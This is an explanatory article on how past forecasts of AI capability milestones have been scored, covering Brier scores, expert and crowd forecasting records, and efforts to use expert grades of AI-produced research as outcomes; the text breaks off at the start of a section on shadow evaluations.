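# Calibration datasets for forecasts of AI capability milestones

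## What is a calibration dataset, and why do AI timeline forecasts lack one?

A calibration dataset is a collection of past forecasts and their outcomes, which people use to judge how much to trust a forecaster or forecasting method. Weather forecasters build one as a by-product of their work. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain learns within a day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained about 70% of the time.

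Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) lack such a record where people most want one. A timeline forecast gives a date, or probabilities over dates, for the arrival of a distant AI milestone. A milestone here is a stated capability or event whose arrival someone can judge. Much of the attention goes to two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the full automation of AI research. AGI is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Neither milestone has been reached by any agreed test, so nobody has a score for forecasting either one.

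Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call this the calibration problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 report from the research organisation RAND. They write that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, and that most older predictions were informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. Skill may also fail to transfer, since a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. The people who know most about AI are not trained forecasters, while "superforecasters", who have proved their accuracy on other subjects, are not AI specialists, and nobody has data showing how to weight the two groups. The questions of transfer and weighting will stay open until there are enough resolved forecasts of distant milestones to score.

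Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that outperform humans at every task) moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large expert surveys a year apart. There is no outcome yet to show whether this change made the forecast more accurate. Even the arrival of AGI would help only a little, because it would test each forecaster on a single event, and we couldn't tell those who understood what was coming from those who guessed the right year by luck.

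The lack of outcomes also hurts forecasters, because most people who predict the date of AGI never learn whether they were right. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew on research into expert judgement to ask whether experts should be good at predicting AI timelines. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it.

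### The parts of a forecast record

A usable record of a single forecast has eight parts:

- the forecaster
- the exact claim
- the probability that the forecaster gave it
- the date of the forecast
- the deadline
- the criteria for resolving the claim, that is, for deciding whether the event happened
- the grader, the person or body who applies those criteria
- the verdict

Few public predictions about AI include all eight. Armstrong and Sotala quote a relatively precise one from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", and saw no need to change it. But the prediction gives no probability. At the end of 2029 a grader will be able to mark it right or wrong, but won't know how badly to score a miss, because a forecaster who was certain would have made a worse error than one who thought the odds were 55%. The Turing test is a trial of whether judges can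 tell a machine from a human in conversation, and the prediction also doesn't specify who judges or for how long.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040. The year is as definite as Kurzweil's, but the prediction is much harder to grade because a reader must first figure out what counts as an Omega point. Two graders could check Schmidhuber's paper in 2041 and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

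Benchmark questions come closer to the ideal. Sarma and colleagues give this example of a well-specified question: "Will an AI system score above 90 percent on MMLU by 2025?" MMLU is a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Even this question needs some tightening. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year. The same report notes that developers often use non-standard prompts to get their published scores, and that outside evaluators often get substantially lower ones. When the best system is a few points short of 90%, the answer could depend on whose score is accepted.

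A record should also keep each forecast's exact wording, because paraphrase alters claims. Armstrong and Sotala first describe Alan Turing's 1950 prediction as a 30% pass rate on his test by the year 2000, but a page later they shorten it to "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which omits the pass rate. The 30% is also not the kind of probability a record needs, since it describes how often the machine would pass, not how confident Turing was. Small changes in a definition can also move the date a long way. In the expert survey with the 2047 median, the median for full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, was 2116.

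### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Once there are several complete records, one can score them. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the events to which the forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. This is a useful property and a fairly low bar. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to improve on a forecaster's predictions, describes two rain forecasters who are both well calibrated, though one is plainly much more useful than the other. What separates them is discrimination, which is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Statisticians often call this "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a forecast.)

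The usual measure that takes in both is the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century, in large part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

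Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is a stated probability and xᵢ is the outcome. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who assigns 50% to every event scores 0.25.

Under squared-error scoring, forecasters cannot expect to gain by stating a probability they don't believe. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is smallest when p equals q, and the second does not depend on p.

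In an invented example, two of five milestones arrive by their deadlines. Forecaster A tries to predict which ones will. Forecaster B gives each a 40% chance, which happens to be the base rate (the share of events in the set that occurred).

| Milestone | Arrived? | A's probability | A's squared error | B's probability | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
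| 2 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 3 | no | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 4 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 5 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.16** | | **0.24** |

B is perfectly calibrated because exactly 40% of the events given a 40% chance happened. A is not, since only two of the three events given 80% happened and neither of the two given 20% did. But A has the better score, and its forecasts would have been more useful to anyone preparing for these milestones, because B's contain no information about which ones to prepare for.

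A decomposition of the Brier score makes the trade explicit. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits it to Murphy, who published it in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration and discrimination are computed from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events. The sum is 0.027 − 0.107 + 0.24 = 0.16 for A and 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for B. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) makes the general point that a forecaster who always gives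 the unconditional probability is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate between outcomes.

With only five forecasts, a single verdict can change a score a lot. If the grader had ruled that milestone 3 did arrive, A's score would have dropped from 0.16 to 0.04.

Timeline forecasts have an extreme form of B's problem. "When will AGI arrive?" can be split into yearly questions (by the end of 2015? by the end of 2016?), and the answer to every one whose date has passed is no. Somebody who said 1% each time has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. But when every outcome is the same, each group's frequency equals the base rate, so the discrimination term is zero for everybody. Such a record can help identify people who kept predicting AGI for the next year, but it can't distinguish a forecaster who understood the field from one who says 1% to any strange question.

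### Ninety-five timeline predictions

The best-known early attempt to judge AI timeline forecasts from a collection of them faced this difficulty and several others. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature back to 1950 and gathered 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala found timelines for human-level AI in 95 of them. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. If the source gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if it gave a year with 50% likelihood, he used that year. If a prediction covered only partial or superintelligent AI, he used its date unchanged.

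The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Predictions also clustered around dates 16 to 25 years after they were made, with 21 of the 62 classed as expert and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert falling in that range. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable both from non-expert predictions and from past failures.

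The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet has no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about method, in which "expert authority" marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, and they agreed that this was an error. Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec appear in both groups. Grace thought the label was fairly closely related to real expertise, but not closely enough to make the comparison very informative. When Armstrong regrouped the data by type of predictor, 54% of predictions from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither in the field nor futurists, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

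The original finding is still cited a decade after the correction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites it as evidence of forecasters' "underwhelming track record". Sarma and colleagues quote it in their account of the calibration problem, in a report drafted primarily by language models and then checked and revised by human researchers. The problem they describe is real even without this finding, but the finding should no longer be used as evidence for it.

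The entries were also less solid than the number 95 suggests. AI Impacts, the research project where Grace worked, later removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and claims that were not about general AI, and added a few missing ones. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* had 65 entries at its last stated count. The same page shows that the dates depend heavily on how a person converts a statement into a number. Under Armstrong's midpoint rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could come out 50 years apart, which is probably not what either speaker meant. The collection also over-represents people with something exciting to announce, and its dates run roughly a decade earlier than those from surveys of similar groups.

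Even with those problems fixed, the collection would not be a calibration dataset, because Armstrong's procedure left each prediction with a year and no probability distribution around it. Of the 95 predicted years, 80 had not yet come, and the other 15 could only be failures because human-level AI had not arrived. The failed predictions resemble the pending ones, which is a reason for suspicion, but this resemblance doesn't measure anyone's accuracy.

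More predictions of the same kind would not help, since many already exist. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018 and lists 19 surveys on the subject going back to 1972.

### Two substitutes

AI forecasting researchers have known for some time that this is their weak point. For their 2020 research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (a later survey has the same title), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked a panel of experts to rate the field's open questions for importance from 1 to 5. The question of how best to validate forecasts, whether against historical data or near-term progress, rated highest, with a mean of 4.62 from the eight experts who rated it.

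One substitute for the missing record is the set of earlier AI predictions that have come due. These concern smaller milestones than AGI, but each milestone has either arrived or not, so a dataset of them can include both outcomes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example from 1995. In the first edition of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Their prediction had a specific target and a widely accepted measure, which predictions of "machine intelligence" lacked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether skill at predicting such milestones carries over to distant ones.

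The other substitute is expert grades of research that AI systems produce. These grades are more relevant than chess ratings to forecasting when AI will automate AI research, one of the distant milestones. In a shadow evaluation, for instance, an AI agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Researchers can collect such grades now, without waiting for AGI.

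A grade by itself, however, is evidence only about the AI system. It becomes calibration data only if somebody stated a probability before seeing it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a nearly complete forecast record. Before the runs, twelve coauthors gave their probability that the agent's paper would earn a "weak accept" or better from the original study's researchers, on a six-point scale like those that AI conferences use. The median answer was 30%. The graders then gave the two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. A 30% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 when the paper is rejected, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. That score is respectable but is very weak evidence of calibration, since a forecaster whose 30% is exactly right should see a rejection seven times in ten.

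## How have past AI predictions fared once they came due?

Several groups have scored near-term AI predictions that have come due, in sets ranging from a handful of questions to about 150. On yes-or-no questions about milestones, experts and crowds have done better than a coin flip, but not clearly better than someone who knew only the base rate. On questions about benchmark scores, most panels have guessed too low. There are exceptions, which matter to anyone hoping to use past errors to correct a timeline forecast.

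### Yes-or-no milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers about human-level AI and about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at the video game StarCraft. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would be until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

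Nobody can score such answers directly, because a Brier score requires a probability for a fixed date. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, was writing six and a half years after the survey. Since a lab might need up to a year to build something feasible, he took the median researcher's probability for 5.5 years after the survey and checked whether any lab had publicly reached the milestone by February 2023. When 5.5 years fell between two of the stated dates, he used the lower probability. For example, the median answers for writing good Python code were 10% after three years and 50% after ten, so he scored that forecast as 10%. He also used 10% for tasks whose 10% date was still to come. Every milestone therefore received a forecast of 10%, 50% or 90%. Levermore warned that this rounding makes the researchers look more conservative than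 they were and penalises them unfairly.

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19. He then tested whether changing the forecasts would improve the score. Making every date 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened it to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks AI would achieve first. But he ran only one shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27.

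Readers disputed several verdicts, and Levermore changed two. He reclassified the StarCraft milestone as unmet because AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the very best. He reclassified explaining one's own game play as met after he played Scrabble with ChatGPT and it explained its moves well. The number of achieved milestones stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose to 0.21.

The whole increase came from the Scrabble verdict. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, so its squared error is 0.25 whichever way the grader rules. The forecast for the explanation task was 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 milestones.

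The revision removed nearly all of the researchers' lead over a simple baseline. Somebody who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. The researchers beat that score by 0.027 before the revision and by 0.002 after it. However, nobody knew the base rate in 2016, and the rounding made the researchers' score somewhat worse. Levermore's conclusion that they did a fairly good job is reasonable if it refers to the overall pace they expected, but much harder to defend if it refers to their ability to tell which milestones would arrive.

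Levermore thought AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The researchers had given only a 10% chance to six of the ten milestones that were achieved, including writing Python, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Four of the seven milestones they had given a 50% chance had not been achieved. Three of those were video games and the fourth was laundry. Levermore thought one of the games, Angry Birds, remained unachieved mainly because no lab had seriously tried.

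The forecasting platform Metaculus has a larger set of milestone questions with much shorter deadlines. Thousands of users post probabilities, which the platform combines into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The forecaster Charles Dillon scored 41 questions about whether a development would occur by a given date. All ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's run, before the answer became obvious.

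The community's Brier score was 0.203. Its forecasts implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. Dillon calculated that a shortfall this large would be unlikely if the crowd were calibrated and the questions were independent. A forecaster who gave every question a 27% chance, the share that eventually happened, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. Some developments failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with the limits of the technology. In one case, nobody seems to have attempted the task. In another, a team met the technical specification but not the requirement to submit the result to a journal.

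Dillon also checked 16 questions with numeric answers. Eight answers showed faster or riskier progress than the platform had forecast and eight showed the opposite, so the forecasts didn't lean either way. But the forecasters were overconfident. Only two of the 16 answers fell inside the range that forecasters thought had a 50% chance of containing them, when about eight should have. Both were counts of papers published on a topic.

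Metaculus later published its own analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numeric ones. On the yes-or-no questions, the community had a Brier score of 0.207. The "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined probability away from 50%, scored 0.182. For numeric questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for a long series of yes-or-no questions about the value ("will it be at most 10? at most 11?"). The community scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who thought every value in the permitted range equally likely.

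Metaculus responded to a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which relied on a subset of questions with a Brier score of 0.237. It simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities as the community, and found that this forecaster would score worse than the community's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation is a good answer to the claim that the forecasts were little better than guesses, but it also shows how little 64 questions can establish. Metaculus acknowledged this limit when it said it did not claim perfect calibration.

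The 50% baseline is also easy to beat when most developments miss their deadlines. The 0.207 is not comparable with Dillon's 0.203 because Metaculus averaged each forecast over the whole time the question was open, including the end, when the answer may be nearly certain, and because its questions covered AI laws, lab funding and export bans as well as capabilities.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are numbers, so forecasts of them can be checked for how far they missed and in which direction. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned an early series of these forecasts, covering the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The two most notable benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters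 both underestimated progress in this series, with some results in the far right tail of their predicted ranges.

For the second year, Steinhardt compared his own forecasts with those of Metaculus and Hypermind, another forecasting platform. His forecast was too low for MMLU and too high for MATH, and Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and could read his predictions, yet the MMLU result was far outside their predicted range. Sarma and colleagues conclude that superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark results after machine-learning researchers had improved at forecasting them. The comparison is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt judged Hypermind's MATH forecast to be better than his own.

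The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a broader comparison of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. By mid-2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, 38 of its questions had resolved. Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

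| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every line. The experts may have come closer because people who work on a technology tend to expect more progress in it, rather than because they understood AI better. On the tournament's climate questions, the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters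 and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

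However, the individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. There was only weak evidence that even the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule. A forecaster could therefore score well overall in this tournament and still have missed the AI results badly.

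### One year of forecasts, question by question

The AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter, surveyed people's forecasts for 2025, recruiting mostly from its own readers and followers. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, analysed the results. The 421 respondents were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction.

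The table lists the seven questions with numeric answers. Respondents could also add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and between 111 and 149 of them gave a valid one for each question. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained the correct answer.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
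|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
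| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The intervals contained the outcome about 77% of the time on average, close to the target of 80%. They did better than the Metaculus forecasts on Dillon's numeric questions, but they covered only seven outcomes, however many people gave intervals for each.

The two closest medians are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem. On FrontierMath, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward, so the near-perfect median for the whole group combines forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. The starting and final scores also came from different testers. OpenAI measured o3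 at about 25%, but Epoch AI, whose tests determined the final score, measured it at no more than 18.7%.

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the level of the starting code and 1 is the level human experts reached. The outcome of 1.13 came from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Nobody had results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher and made the forecast an underestimate instead of accurate.

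A correction to the OSWorld result raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publication. The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in a July update, and a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so a score from December 2025 doesn't measure quite the same thing as one from a year earlier.

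The clearest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where some respondents paid little attention to the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores because evidence of hacking ability would invite scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high, by 7 points. Several respondents overestimated because they argued, sensibly, that companies would optimise their models for the test or that scores climb quickly once they pass 70%.

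The forecasters did worst on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey's starting figure for OpenAI was out of date, from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculated that this could explain only part of the error. If respondents had started from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple in a year, the fastest growth many of them had in mind, they would have forecast $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The forecasters also expected AI to become a far more prominent public concern than it did.

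The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk level in four areas of its safety framework. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose. The fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from the framework in April. The three median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, almost entirely because of the 30% forecast. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to develop a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI knows of no evidence that they were wrong. But a model could also meet the criteria for the higher level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents did not expect that either.

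### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions have deadlines at the end of 2026 or later, but AI systems have already passed some of the median forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute wrote that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

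The direction of this error is clear, but its size is less clear. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the problem set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the survey was taken, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, and the forecast differed from the result by about three problems.

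In April and May 2026, a survey asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the 80% "time horizon" of AI models at the end of the year. This measure, used by the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of software task, in human expert time, that a model completes with 80% success. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two, more than seven months before the end of the year.

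Todd (2026), a member of the same panel, adds more cases from it in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025 and the institute gives 33%, both above the experts' forecast.

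Todd's most striking example is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Full validation could take years, so a careful grader would leave this question open for now. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

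Forecasts that events settle before the deadline will be mostly underestimates, even if the panel as a whole has no bias. If the deadline is the end of 2026, a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong in July, as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but that could not be confirmed in October.

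The same effect appeared years earlier on Metaculus, where the resolved questions alone seemed to be strong evidence that AI was advancing faster than forecast. Dillon looked at 41 questions that asked for the date of some development. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the community predicted. When he also considered the unresolved questions, he found that only two of the five developments the community had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then had happened. The panel's early misses are real, and some are very large, but no one can say how common such misses are until the rest of its 2026 questions come due.

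### Do the errors share a direction?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores. Participants in the 2022 tournament guessed too low on all three language-model benchmarks, and the LEAP panel has done the same on programming and mathematics. Even the AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress, guessed too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Todd's explanation for his own errors probably applies to many other people. Benchmark progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. If this is the main cause, the underestimates are largely one mistake repeated across many benchmarks, and forecasters who have since adopted the faster trend have already corrected it.

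People who make bold public predictions tend to expect too much progress. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates a dozen such predictions about 2025 and finds nine wrong, or probably wrong, for this reason. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best model reached 37.2%. Taylor warns that people who expect impressive results are more likely to make notable near-term predictions. The detailed scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

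An enthusiast's prediction in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. The researchers' median date was 2054. If the proof announced in September 2026 holds up, the enthusiast's date was about nine months too early and the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. A yes-or-no grade at the end of 2025 would have counted only against the enthusiast.

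The direction of the error also depends on what people were forecasting. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected slower progress on coding and faster progress on video games than occurred. The Metaculus community expected more developments than occurred, even though many other forecasters were surprised by how quickly benchmark scores rose.

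Part of this difference may come from the form of the questions. AI companies repeatedly test new models on popular benchmarks, and only the highest score counts. A milestone such as winning at Angry Birds is met only if somebody attempts it and publishes the result in the required form. Forecasts of benchmark scores can therefore be too low while forecasts of named events are too high, without the two findings contradicting each other about how capable AI is.

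So the record does not supply a single correction for timeline forecasts. Moving every date earlier because panels underestimated MATH and FrontierMath would have made the 2016 researchers' forecasts worse, and it would have made the Metaculus community's excess of expected developments larger. A correction would have to come from the same kind of forecaster and the same kind of question, and for most combinations the scored sets contain very few cases:

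| Set of forecasts | Forecasters | Resolved questions | Time span | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, scored by Levermore | Machine-learning researchers (median answers) | 32 | 5.5 years, plus one year to build | Brier score on rounded probabilities | 0.19, then 0.21; too slow on text and coding, too fast on games and robotics |
| Metaculus, scored by Dillon | Platform community | 41 yes-or-no, 16 numeric | Median of 77 days for the yes-or-no questions | Brier score a quarter of the way through; share of answers within the 50% range | 0.203; about 17 developments expected, 11 happened; 2 of 16 numeric answers in range |
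| Metaculus, scored by Metaculus | 2,052 users on yes-or-no questions, 1,114 on numeric ones | 64 yes-or-no, 88 numeric | Varied | Brier score and continuous ranked probability score, averaged over each question's life | 0.207 and 0.096 for the community |
| Benchmark contests, scored by Steinhardt | Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind | 2 main benchmarks in the second-year comparison | About one year | Outcome against predicted range | Too low on MMLU, mixed on MATH |
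| 2022 tournament, scored by the Forecasting Research Institute | 169 superforecasters and domain experts | 38 of 172, on several subjects | Up to three years | Standardised accuracy; probability given to the outcome | Groups about equal overall; both too low on AI, superforecasters more so |
| AI Digest survey, analysed by Epoch AI | 421 respondents, mostly with short timelines | 7 numeric, 3 yes-or-no | One year | Median against outcome; success of 80% intervals | Close on two benchmarks, too low on revenue, too high on public concern |
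| LEAP panel, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute and Todd | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Few; most 2026 deadlines still to come | Months to about a year | Median against results so far | Too low where events have already overtaken the forecast |

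## Can expert grading of AI-produced research supply the outcomes?

Forecasts of very fast AI progress usually depend on AI systems taking over AI research. The argument is that each generation of systems will then help build the next, and distant milestones will arrive soon after. A record of who correctly predicted AI's research ability would therefore be better evidence about these timelines than a record of who correctly predicted laundry-folding robots.

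Benchmarks supply plenty of outcomes because a program can score them automatically. On some of them, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) already beat human experts, for example at training a small language model more efficiently. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that such tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which hypotheses to test, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when an approach has failed.

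Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of that study's core team, explain in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that the gap could matter so much because the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a program can check the results of half the work in AI research, and agents speed up that half by a factor of 100. Research as a whole would still go less than twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim to know how much of the work a program can't check. If AI companies can automate most of their progress by improving measurable scores, grades of open-ended research will test a skill that the timelines don't depend on.

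### Six days on someone else's question

For their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues worked with the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so an agent could not have learned the results in training or found them online. These researchers stated each paper's central research question without hinting at promising approaches, and helped choose a budget large enough to make progress on it.

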